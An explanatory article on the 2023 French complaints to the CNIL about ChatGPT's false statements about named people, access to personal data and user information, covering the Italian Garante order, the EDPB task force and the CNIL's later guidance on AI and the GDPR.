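# The First French Complaints against ChatGPT and the CNIL's Response, from 2023

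## The complaints of April 2023 and their background

In April 2023 at least five people or groups complained to the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. Three complainants are publicly known: Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International, the developer David Libeau and the member of parliament Éric Bothorel. The complaints concerned false statements about named people, access to personal data and the information that OpenAI gave to users. On 13 April the CNIL opened a control procedure, a formal inspection that comes before any decision on whether an organisation broke the law. Ireland took over the lead role in supervising OpenAI in February 2024. The CNIL has no known published decision on the complaints, but it may not have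 closed the files.

### The CNIL and the law it applies

A French law of 1978 created the CNIL as an independent authority, and ministers cannot give it orders. It advises the government and companies, handles complaints, inspects organisations and can fine them. The CNIL (2024) reported that it had 288 posts and a budget of €26.3 million in 2023. That year it received 16,433 complaints, up 35%, carried out 340 inspections, and issued 168 formal notices to comply and 42 sanctions, 36 of them fines. One inspection can cover several complaints, as the ChatGPT inspection did, but there were nearly fifty complaints for every inspection, so most presumably lead to none.

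The main law at issue is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not be private or true, so a wrong date of birth attached to a named politician is still personal data. Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. In April 2023, the controller for ChatGPT was OpenAI.

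A complaint under Article 77 of the GDPR asks an authority to examine an alleged breach of the complainant's rights. Unlike a lawsuit, it cannot win the complainant damages. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome. Article 77 does not require it to tell anyone else, so a case can close without any public record.

### Where ChatGPT handles personal data

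In *IA génératives*, a CNIL talk of 5 June 2023, Vallet (2023) considered the training data, the language model and the user interface separately because personal data raise different questions in each.

Vallet put the volume of the training data, the text from which the model learned, at about 570 gigabytes and listed some of its sources, including Reddit, the newspapers Le Figaro and Ouest-France, the French research body CNRS and the European Parliament. Such websites name many people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI later told the Italian authority that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available collection of web text. It added that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed it to learn how language works and to answer users' questions. Both statements are in the Garante's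 *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian investigation.

Training produces the model, a very large set of numbers that the software uses to predict the next piece of a text. The model has no separate record for each person that someone could look up and correct. It can still contain personal data, and Vallet listed several known ways of getting such data out. For example, a model can memorise passages of its training text, and an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Vallet left the model's legal status open. According to the slides, OpenAI had told the Italian authority that it could not correct data in the model.

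The chat service, the part that users see, collects their account details and whatever they type, and produces answers that may be about other people. Vallet asked whether it is a breach of the GDPR if ChatGPT generates something inaccurate about a person, a question central to much of the French dispute. Vilain's complaint concerned only the chat service, since it was about the sign-up process. Libeau and Bothorel also started from what they saw on the screen, but a lasting correction of a false answer may require a change to the underlying model, which OpenAI said it could not edit in that way.

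### The Italian order of 30 March 2023

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, opening an investigation on its own initiative after learning of a ChatGPT bug from the press. On 20 March 2023 the bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The company contacted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected.

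Ten days after the bug, on 30 March, the Garante issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It announced the order on 31 March. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out its four grounds:

- **Information.** OpenAI did not properly tell users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it did with those data. A privacy policy did exist. But the Garante later found that it was available only in English, that it covered only users, and that newcomers could not read it before entering their details.
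- **Legal basis.** The GDPR allows processing only on one of a list of justifications, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. The Garante saw no proper basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms.
- **Accuracy.** ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data about people.
- **Age checks.** OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but it had no means of checking anyone's age.

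OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported. The block did not fully satisfy the Italian order, which the press called a ban but which was about data. A commenter on a blog post by Libeau objected at the time that blocking Italian internet addresses did nothing about the data on Italians that the model kept using everywhere else. That seems right, because the order covered all processing of those people's data through ChatGPT, whoever was using it.

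OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke with the Garante by video on 5 April, and letters followed on 6 and 7 April. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante promised to suspend the order if OpenAI carried out seven measures by 30 April, and set later dates for two more. It published the terms on 12 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used data for training, and put a link to it where people could read it before signing up. It had to justify training on users' data by consent or legitimate interest rather than by contract. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. The two later measures were a public information campaign, due on 15 May, and a plan for real age verification, due on 31 May.

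One condition that bears directly on the French complaints required OpenAI to give people a tool for correcting inaccurate data about themselves or, where correction was technically impossible, for having the data erased. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven demands. On correction, however, the Garante records only that the company was continuing its research and would take requests by email or through a form. ChatGPT came back the same day, two days before the deadline, as ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported. Italy let the service return although OpenAI had not solved the problem of correction, and erasure remained the fallback.

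The Garante continued its investigation and eventually fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025) analyses the fine, which an Italian court later annulled, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

### From two complaints to five

Vallet places the French complaints after the Italian order, and they came within days of it. On Wednesday 5 April the CNIL confirmed to the news agency AFP that it had received two complaints, but it had not yet announced a full investigation. According to AFP's report, published in The Jakarta Post as *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023), the complainants were Vilain and Libeau, and Vilain complained first. Vilain had tried to open an account and objected that OpenAI never asked for consent to terms of use or a privacy policy. Libeau had asked ChatGPT about himself and received an answer containing invented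 websites and events.

By 13 April there were five complaints, according to *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023), which names one more complainant, Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament. *European Scrutiny of ChatGPT Grows as Probes Increase* (Asokan, 2023) reported that ChatGPT had got Bothorel's date of birth and work history wrong. Libeau suspected that ChatGPT had little data about him because he was not famous. That explanation is harder to apply to a sitting member of parliament, whose career is a matter of public record.

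The other two complainants remain unidentified. This count safely assumes that the five complaints of 13 April include the two of 5 April. Neither Blocman nor Asokan names anyone besides Bothorel, and AFP's report predates the later complaints. The two may be private individuals who never spoke to the press, and authorities can protect such people's names even when they publish the result. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), on a 2023 Dutch complaint against OpenAI, omits the complainant's name. Without the names, nobody outside the CNIL can say for certain what the two complaints alleged, or whether they added anything to the other three.

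According to Blocman, France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed blocking ChatGPT and wanted France to set rules that would keep innovation in line with "the principles we hold dear". CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Racking Up Privacy Complaints in EU, Regulators Asked to Investigate* reports that he nevertheless believed ChatGPT did not comply with the GDPR at the time. The article paraphrases him, so it is uncertain how strongly he put this. His statement had no legal force, since the power to stop the processing lay with the CNIL.

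The minister and the known complainants held similar views on a ban. Bothorel told the broadcaster BFMTV that the aim was to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR, and Vilain told AFP "We are not anti-tech". Libeau came closest to the Italian position. In *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*, he called banning a technology a poor solution but kept a halt to the processing as a last resort if OpenAI did not follow European rules. He also doubted that such a system could ever respect the rights to access, correction and erasure. If that doubt is justified, a halt may be the only option left, and demanding compliance would differ little from demanding a ban.

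### Why France could act on its own

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company with its main establishment in one EU country normally deals with that country's authority in cross-border cases. The mechanism did not apply to OpenAI in April 2023 because the company had no such establishment. Each national authority was therefore competent on its own territory, and the CNIL did not have to work through a lead authority elsewhere. The Garante relied on the same reasoning for its own powers, and Vallet confirmed in June that the one-stop-shop did not cover ChatGPT.

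The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so it applied to OpenAI even though the company is based in the United States. OpenAI partly accepted this in the Italian proceedings. It argued that the regulation had not applied to its work before 30 November 2022, and that it became applicable once people in the EU had found ChatGPT and begun to use it as a service.

The national authorities therefore acted separately. Italy had already acted on its own initiative. On 13 April, Spain opened an investigation, also on its own initiative, and France opened a procedure in response to complaints. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities coordinate, set up a task force on ChatGPT at the same time.

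Sources disagree about when OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. OpenAI told the Garante that it had been preparing the company before the March bug and formally created it a few days after discovering the problem, which would mean it already existed when the French complaints arrived. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, says that OpenAI established the company on 15 February 2024. The later date most likely marks a change of role. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* quotes an email in which OpenAI told users that the Irish company would now provide ChatGPT to residents of the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The change in data processing was due on 15 February. In April 2023 the company was newly registered and did not yet run the service, so Ireland had no lead role and the CNIL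 was free to take up the complaints itself.

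## The three legal claims: information, access and accuracy

The complaints that the CNIL took up claimed that OpenAI failed to inform people properly, that it gave them no real access to their data, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about them. The European Data Protection Board's ChatGPT task force set out the European authorities' joint view of all three claims in a report on 23 May 2024. Those views were "preliminary", as William Fry notes, and bind neither OpenAI nor the CNIL.

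### Information

Vilain's objection that nobody asked her to consent to terms of use or a privacy policy is imprecise under the GDPR. Terms of use are a contract between a company and its customer. Articles 12 to 14 require a controller to tell people who is using their data, why, on what legal basis and for how long, and what rights they have. A privacy policy provides this information, and nobody has to agree to it. Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data in Article 6, and a company that relies on another does not have to ask for it, so a missing tick-box is not a breach by itself.

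Vilain's case could be put better. Article 13 requires a company to inform people when it collects their data, so a sign-up page that took someone's details before showing the policy would break it. The Garante found that fault in Italy. AFP's account of Vilain's complaint, in The Jakarta Post, leaves open whether she could have read the policy first, and the CNIL would have had to check. Her point about the terms may matter too. The Garante told OpenAI to stop using a contract to justify training on users' data, which implies that the company had done so. If users never accepted any terms, it is hard to see what that contract was.

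The task force applied Article 13 to what people type into ChatGPT and wanted OpenAI to tell users that it might train on their input. Users often also type in facts about other people. OpenAI cannot make users responsible for ensuring that their prompts comply with the GDPR, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. Canadian authorities were still pressing OpenAI about consent in May 2026, as Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information announced in *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026).

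Libeau and Bothorel were in a different position from Vilain, because OpenAI had most likely collected data about them from the web long before they opened ChatGPT. When a controller gets data from somewhere other than the person it concerns, Article 14 normally requires the controller to inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In those cases, the controller must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

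Verdict quotes the task force as finding it "usually not practicable or possible to inform each data subject" about web scraping. The article presents this as part of the case against OpenAI, but legally it helps the company because it supports using the exception. Marie-Laure Denis, the president of the CNIL, was similarly mild before the law committee of the National Assembly on 11 September 2023. According to the published text, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale* (2023), people should "ideally" know that their data are in a training set.

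A public notice would thus probably satisfy the duty towards Libeau and Bothorel. OpenAI had no such notice for non-users when the Garante stepped in, so the claim was good in early April 2023 and weakened once the company published one. How much such a notice must contain is less certain. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, applies a national version of the GDPR and expects developers to publish the sources and categories of data behind a model. It considers a phrase like "publicly accessible information" too vague, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

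### Access

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it processes data about them and, if it does, get a copy. The organisation must also explain why it processes the data, name the recipients or types of recipient, and share what it knows about the data's source. It has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. For ChatGPT, requests about a user's own account are easy to answer, but those about the training data and the model are much harder.

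OpenAI can readily export account details and chat logs. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 1,633,986 access requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which OpenAI denied 534, and gives an average response time of less than 72 hours. That speed suggests automatic exports of account data, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI handles requests for other personal data. When a complainant represented by the privacy group noyb asked for access, OpenAI reportedly sent only account information, according to datenschutz notizen's *A closer look at noyb's complaint against OpenAI*. An export would have given Libeau his own questions and the false biography he got in reply, but not what ChatGPT told other people about him. Those answers are in other users' chat logs, and Article 15 does not allow a copy to harm the rights of others.

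Access requests are harder to meet for training data. OpenAI told a Dutch complainant in 2024 that it had no index linking the data to particular people, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but the search would miss other mentions of the person. A commenter under Libeau's blog post had noted in 2023 that names are not unique, so a search for a common name would return other people's data along with the applicant's.

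Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not gather extra information just to identify someone, but the right of access applies again if the person supplies enough information to be identified. Libeau could have supplied his name, his website and the title of a font he had designed, which would have given OpenAI something to search for, even if the results were incomplete.

Nobody can read a person's data directly from the model, and a copy of its numerical parameters would mean nothing to the applicant. Denis said that the right of access must still take some concrete form for the model, but he did not specify one. OpenAI could ask the model a set of questions about the applicant and hand over the answers, but these would be only a sample of what it could produce. Small changes in wording can lead to quite different answers, and the model chooses its words partly at random. *Reputation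 Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) rules out checking every possible input for these reasons.

There is no public sign that any of the French complainants sent OpenAI an access request before going to the CNIL. AFP's report, Libeau's post and Asokan's account of Bothorel's complaint mention none. Article 77 does not require one, but without it a complainant cannot argue that OpenAI failed to respond, and must argue instead that OpenAI built a system in which the right of access could not work. Article 12 obliges controllers to make it easier for people to use their rights, and Article 25 requires them to build data protection in from the start. Both support that argument, but it is harder to prove than a failure to answer a request.

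A Polish complainant, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, wrote to OpenAI before filing his complaint. He asked what data the company held about him and how it had obtained them, but never got a comprehensible answer. At one point OpenAI tried to settle the matter by blocking ChatGPT from generating data about him, which did not answer his question.

### Accuracy

Libeau first asked ChatGPT who had created the "Hacked" font, inspired by the logo of the video game Watch Dogs, and it correctly named David Libeau, a graphic designer based in France. He then asked what else this man had done and got what he described as "a totally fake biography". During his tests, ChatGPT also called him "David Libeskind", then gave the right surname when he regenerated the answer.

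Bothorel's case is simpler, because anyone can check a member of parliament's date of birth and career.

The legal argument behind both complaints runs as follows:

1. A false statement about an identifiable person is personal data.
2. OpenAI is the controller for the statements that ChatGPT generates.
3. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate in view of the purpose for which the controller processes them.
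4. OpenAI must therefore take every reasonable step to correct or erase false statements about people, and under Article 16 a person can demand correction.

The first premise is sound because, if the GDPR protected only true information, the right to rectification would have nothing to correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also counts an invented biography or date of birth as personal data. Calling the answer a guess would probably not help OpenAI. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2020) that the accuracy principle extends even to opinions about people, though other lawyers disagree.

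Binns and Edwards imagine a model that completes the name "Mia Müller" with "has lied" only because both halves of the name appeared near talk of lying in its training data. If the model learned nothing about any actual Mia Müller, they accept that the sentence may refer to nobody. This limit doesn't apply to Libeau's example, because the correct answer about the font had already singled him out, so the "he" in his next question could only mean him.

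OpenAI chose the training data, built the model and decided to offer it to the public. Those choices make it a controller, even though Libeau prompted the statement by typing the question himself. The task force's refusal to shift responsibility for prompts onto users supports this view.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what ChatGPT is for. If its purpose is to produce plausible text, a wrong birthday may be accurate enough. The task force accepted part of this argument. According to William Fry's summary of the report, the purpose of the processing is not necessarily to give factually accurate information. But the task force also found that users are likely to take the answers as fact, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*, and it held that the accuracy principle still applied. This seems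 right for a service that people use to look things up. Binns and Edwards cite the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who observed in a discussion of libel that AI companies advertise their chatbots as generally reliable, while admitting a risk of error, and do not describe them as writers of fiction.

The law still requires only reasonable steps, which suggests, on the question Vallet raised, that one wrong answer about a person is not necessarily a breach. A company is in a much worse legal position if it learns of the error and leaves it in place. It would therefore matter whether Libeau or Bothorel had asked OpenAI for a correction before complaining, and neither is known to have done so.

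### The objection that a model stores no facts

A commenter under Libeau's post criticized the whole approach, arguing that the name "David Libeau" does not exist in the model because the software splits it into the fragments "David", "Lib", "e" and "au". The commenter wrote that training spreads what the model learns across all its parameters: "Learning is not copying. Generating is not retrieving." The commenter added that users are warned to check what they read. Libeau replied that any computer splits words into characters, and that this does not stop the words from being personal data. He argued that probabilities attached to an identifiable person are personal data too, and that people should be able to have the processing stopped whether the data is called "stored" or "learned".

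The American technology blog Techdirt made much the same objection a year later, in response to noyb's complaint that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, an error like the one Bothorel had reported. *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* describes ChatGPT as a "digital guessing machine" with no database behind it, and so nothing to correct. The blog compares it to a friend who makes up somebody's birthday, and argues that nobody would say the friend had violated that person's privacy or had to memorise the right date.

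The comparison with a friend fails on legal grounds. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and a remark in conversation is not automated processing, whereas OpenAI runs a commercial service on computers. The GDPR covers automated processing whether or not the data is in a "structured filing system". Some of Techdirt's readers suggested that the law covers only such systems, but that condition applies to manual records. The law counts use and disclosure as processing, as well as storage. When ChatGPT displays a false date of birth beside Bothorel's name, it is disclosing information about him, wherever the date came from.

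Whether the model itself contains personal data is a separate and more difficult question. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, for reasons similar to those of Libeau's critic: the model holds fragments of words and abstract numbers, and it reflects patterns of language. Binns and Edwards dispute each point. Many names are single units in OpenAI's models, including "Müller", the authority's example. The model also represents a name differently depending on the words around it, which is how it can tell one footballer called Müller from another. Encryption and compression also turn text into unreadable numbers, but the text remains personal data for anyone who can recover it. Patterns of language can also contain facts about a person, as when the words "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often come just before "Obama".

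Binns and Edwards have the stronger argument on this point, at least for people who appear often enough in the training data. Even Techdirt conceded that a model can sometimes recreate something close to the original text. Libeau and Bothorel did not need to win this dispute to show that ChatGPT's answers were inaccurate personal data. But the dispute matters for the remedy, because an order to correct the model assumes that the model contains something to correct.

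The sceptics are right that ChatGPT's errors are hard to correct. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a model can produce false statements even if its training data contained no false information. A later version of the paper describes a test on 1 April 2024, in which ChatGPT was asked identical questions about a dead chemistry professor in two conversations and gave different wrong answers, including about the date of death, so there was no single error to find and replace. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the right to rectification presumes that someone can trace a mistake to a particular place, which is rarely possible when text is generated partly by chance.

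The task force held that technical impossibility does not excuse a controller from complying with the GDPR. It wanted OpenAI to tell users that answers may be "biased or made up", but its report, quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), found such measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The task force did not say how accurate ChatGPT would have to be.

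### What a correction would require

In April 2023 Libeau proposed four features that a system like ChatGPT would need, and tied each to an article of the GDPR. Five months later Denis told the National Assembly that inspectors must examine such a system at three levels: the chat application, the training database and the underlying model. The two schemes largely overlap, although Denis was not replying to Libeau.

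| Libeau's feature | GDPR article | What Denis said on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sources with every answer | 5 (lawfulness and accuracy) | Chat: users must know how OpenAI handles what they type. She did not mention sources for answers. |
| A browser to extract every occurrence of a name from the training data and the model's output | 15 (access) | Training data: people must be able to use their rights in practice, even over data from the open web. Model: access must take a concrete form. |
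| An editor to change the model, or retrain it, without selected personal data | 16 and 17 (rectification and erasure) | Model: rectification is technically impossible, so other tools must correct its errors. |
| Limits that stop the system generating a person's name or data | 21 (objection) | Model: the right to object must take a concrete form. |

They differ most over the model editor. Denis said it was "technically impossible" to rectify data inside a trained model because that would mean retraining it completely. Retraining makes correction very expensive rather than impossible, and Libeau had listed it as an option. Denis suggested adding modules that correct the model's mistakes from outside. OpenAI had told the Garante much the same, so by September 2023 the company and the head of the French authority agreed on the technical point.

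Both may have overstated the point even then. Binns and Edwards report that in 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues had traced individual facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, to particular computations inside a GPT model. In principle, an engineer could use such a method to replace a wrong date of birth for Bothorel. It would probably help Libeau less, because his false biography may not have existed anywhere in the model before he asked for it. Retraining the model without his data would not produce a correct biography either, because the model would then have less information about him.

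In practice OpenAI relied on suppression. When the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff asked it in 2023 to erase his data after ChatGPT had told people he was dead, the company apparently filtered his name. Vallet compared this approach to the right to be forgotten on search engines, where the operator hides a result but leaves the web page alone. He added that the comparison is limited, because a search engine indexes websites while a language model has many other uses. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports the task force's observation that OpenAI steers people "from rectification to erasure" when it cannot correct an answer.

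By 2026 this had become a formal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can ask the company, with or without an account, to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants must prove their identity, link to the chats in question and explain what is wrong. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, including the person's role in public life. This would suit Libeau fairly well, since he could have the invented biography suppressed. It suits Bothorel less, because voters have a reason to ask about their representative's career, and leaving it out of an answer does not correct the errors about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that deleting one answer rectifies nothing if the model makes the same mistake at the next prompt, and it treats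 the authorities' acceptance of filters as a concession to that fact.

ChatGPT can also now search the web and cite its sources, which partly provides the first feature on Libeau's list. This weakens Techdirt's objection too, since the blog conceded that noyb's complaint would make more sense against a system that retrieves data. If ChatGPT takes a wrong date of birth from a web page, Bothorel can point to the page and OpenAI can stop using it. When the model answers without searching, it still gives no such source.

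## The CNIL's control procedure and its guidance on AI

On 13 April 2023, the CNIL opened a control procedure to establish what OpenAI was doing, which it had to know before deciding whether the company had broken the law on information, access or accuracy. No findings are known to have been published. Over the same period, the CNIL published a good deal of guidance for AI developers in general, which answers some of the questions the complainants had raised.

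### From complaint to sanction

The figures below, from the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024), show how few cases reach the later steps.

| Step | What happens | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Someone asks the CNIL to examine an alleged breach | 16,433 |
| Control | CNIL agents investigate how an organisation uses personal data and record the facts | 340 |
| Formal notice | The president of the CNIL orders the organisation to comply | 168 |
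| Sanction | The CNIL's sanctions committee, or its chair alone in simple cases, imposes a fine or another penalty | 42 |

The rows do not follow one group of cases through the year. A sanction often ends a control that began years earlier. In June 2023, for example, the CNIL fined the advertising company Criteo €40 million over complaints from 2018. The CNIL can also impose a sanction after a control without first issuing a formal notice.

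Complaints and tip-offs prompted 57% of the CNIL's 340 controls in 2023. Agents carried out 157 on site, usually without warning, and 128 online, where they looked at a website or app as any visitor would and noted the information it gave users and the data it collected. The CNIL sent a written questionnaire in 38 cases and summoned the organisation to a hearing at its offices in 17.

It is not publicly known which of these methods the CNIL used on OpenAI. An online check would have suited Vilain's complaint, since an agent could open an account and record what the sign-up page showed and in what order. The CNIL could not have examined the training data or the model this way, so it would have needed to question OpenAI about them in writing or at a hearing. An unannounced visit was hardly practical with a company in San Francisco. The CNIL has some leverage over a company that ignores its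 questions, because failing to cooperate is itself a breach. In 2023, it penalised 15 organisations for failing to cooperate.

Once the agents have finished, the president can close the file, remind the organisation of its legal obligations, issue a formal notice, or start sanction proceedings, according to the CNIL's *Les procédures de sanction*. A formal notice is not a penalty, and the CNIL may take no further action if the company complies. In the ordinary sanction procedure, the committee can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, and can back an order with a penalty of up to €100,000 a day. A simplified procedure, with fines of at most €20,000, is reserved for easy cases, which would not include a dispute over whether a language model can correct a date of birth.

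The CNIL published only 14 of its 42 sanctions in 2023, and the law forbids it to name organisations that it fines under the simplified procedure. It can choose whether to publish a formal notice. The OpenAI procedure could therefore have ended in a closure, a reminder or a formal notice without the public knowing, or it could still be open.

### The public record of the OpenAI procedure

When it opened the procedure more than three years ago, the CNIL told the trade publication Asokan was writing for that it "may be a few weeks or several months" before it finished.

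A month later, on 16 May 2023, the CNIL confirmed in its action plan on AI that it had received several complaints against OpenAI and had opened a control. The plan, the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), listed the investigation of complaints as the last of three priorities for its AI controls that year, after "augmented" surveillance cameras and the use of algorithms against fraud. It also named three things the CNIL would look for in anyone developing or using AI with personal data:

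- a data protection impact assessment, the document in which a controller sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them
- measures to inform people
- measures that let people use their rights, adapted to AI

The last two items on the list match the complaints about information and access. None of the known complainants had raised impact assessments. Accuracy, the main concern of Libeau and Bothorel, was not listed separately, although the right to rectification would partly cover it. Elsewhere in the plan, the CNIL named accuracy as a topic for future guidance on choosing training data.

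In the same passage, the CNIL said that the legal framework for training and using generative AI still needed clarifying, and that it would do this itself. It was therefore investigating OpenAI while still deciding what to require of such companies.

On 5 June, Vallet described the matter as "une procédure en cours" (a procedure under way). The slides also give the best public indication of what the CNIL then expected of ChatGPT. Users had to be able to learn how OpenAI handled their data, object to its further use, get access to it and have inaccurate data erased through safety mechanisms. This list, which did not include correction, was close to what the Garante had accepted in Italy five weeks earlier.

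Little is documented about the procedure after Denis's appearance before the National Assembly in September 2023. In January 2024, when she was a candidate for a second term, deputies asked her in writing about enforcement against companies from outside Europe. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, Denis (2024) replied that a company's location did not affect its chance of a control, and that the CNIL had imposed ten sanctions on major technology companies since 2019, totalling €510 million. She did not mention OpenAI, although the procedure was then nine months old.

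Neither the AI chapter nor the chapter on controls in the CNIL's 2023 annual report mentions the procedure. The report's calendar of the year's main events has entries for 3 and 24 April 2023 and for the action plan in May, but none for 13 April. Denis's forewords to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) and *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) discuss AI at length but do not name OpenAI. *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026), the CNIL's review of its 2025 penalties, lists their main subjects as cookies, employee monitoring and data security.

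This omission is weak evidence about whether the file is open. The CNIL does write about unfinished controls, but without naming those involved. Its 2023 report describes checks on six supermarkets, half of which were using AI to detect theft, and identifies neither the shops nor the supplier. It would have been hard to describe a control of ChatGPT without identifying OpenAI. The omission suggests that no public sanction or notice had resulted, because the CNIL would have had good reason to report one.

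### The European task force

The request for a joint response came from Spain, whose authority, the AEPD, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in early April 2023 to make ChatGPT a priority for common action, according to *Spain initiates pre-investigative proceedings against OpenAI, owner of ChatGPT* (Cañedo and Rodriguez Castro, 2023). The board discussed the matter on 13 April, at a remote meeting that the CNIL attended. The minutes, *78th Plenary meeting* (EDPB, 2023), list the item under "any other business". After the Italian authority described what it had done, the members decided to create a task force and declared the discussion confidential. They also agreed to draw up a separate mandate on generative AI for one of the board's expert groups.

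The task force could exchange information and encourage cooperation, but only a national authority could find that OpenAI had broken the law or fine it. By contrast, the board's main business that day was to adopt a binding decision on Facebook's transfers of data to the United States, which the EDPB (2023) announced alongside the task force. It could do this because Ireland, as lead authority for Facebook's parent company Meta, had circulated a draft decision and other authorities had objected to it. OpenAI had no lead authority and there was no draft decision, so the board had no dispute to settle.

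The board specified the task force's mandate only on 16 January 2024, nine months after creating the task force. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks for the authorities: exchanging information about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, coordinating public statements about that work, and quickly identifying issues that needed a common approach. The agreement on public statements may be one reason the CNIL said so little, though it had already been quiet for months by January 2024.

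The task force's main tool was a common questionnaire covering the legal basis for processing, the information given to people, security, how long OpenAI kept data, and people's rights. Several authorities sent it to OpenAI, according to The Decoder, which does not name them. The CNIL may have been one, as a written questionnaire is among its normal forms of control and the topics match its action plan. Asking the same questions spared OpenAI a different set from each country and made the answers comparable. The task force's report still left each authority free to reach its own analysis in its own investigation, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

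### The CNIL's guidance for developers

The CNIL announced a dedicated AI department on 23 January 2023, before the Italian order and the French complaints. It set up the department that summer with lawyers, engineers and analysts who also advise the rest of the authority. In the 2025 report, Denis says the department has six of the CNIL's 303 staff and will need to grow.

On 11 October 2023 the CNIL published draft practical sheets on building training datasets, and by 15 December it had received 43 responses from companies, research institutes, trade unions and individuals. In the sheets, the CNIL responded to the objection that the GDPR made AI development impossible. The GDPR requires a company to state a specific purpose for using data, and the CNIL explained how to do this for a general-purpose model whose final uses are still unknown. It concluded that the duty to collect no more data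 than necessary does not rule out very large datasets. It also said that developers could often reuse datasets compiled by others, and could keep training data for a long time if they had good reason.

All of this concerned developers. The CNIL left the rights of people whose data appeared in the datasets to a later set of sheets, so it had not yet issued detailed guidance on access or correction when the lead role passed to Ireland in February 2024.

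In its guidance of 7 February 2025, the CNIL recommended that developers tell people when a model may have memorised their data, but allowed a general notice on a website where contacting each person was not feasible. For a model trained on many sources, naming the categories of source or a few of the main sources would usually be enough. On people's rights, the CNIL asked developers to try to make their models anonymous and to prevent them from disclosing personal data. It also accepted that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty could sometimes justify refusing a request.

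This last point is hard to reconcile with the task force's view, nine months earlier, that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. The two positions can both hold if a company that cannot change its model must still protect the person in some other way. The CNIL leans towards that answer in its recommendations, which treat filters on a model's output as a fallback when retraining would be disproportionate.

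In June 2025 the CNIL added its final text on legitimate interest. This legal basis lets a company use data without consent if its interest is lawful, the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The CNIL accepted that developers could rely on it to train models, including on text collected from the web, provided they took precautions. They should decide in advance what to collect, delete what they do not need, and leave out sites that use a robots.txt file to refuse automated collection. Vallet had raised robots.txt as an open question two years earlier.

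The CNIL has also built a tool for tracing openly published AI models, and lists it in the 2025 report. Other developers copy and adapt such models, so personal data in one may remain in models derived from it. The tool does not help with ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish the models behind it.

### What the complainants could now expect

Vilain's claim to be asked for consent would be no stronger under the 2025 texts than it was in 2023, and perhaps weaker, since the CNIL has accepted another legal basis for training. She would still have the right under Article 13 to see the privacy information first.

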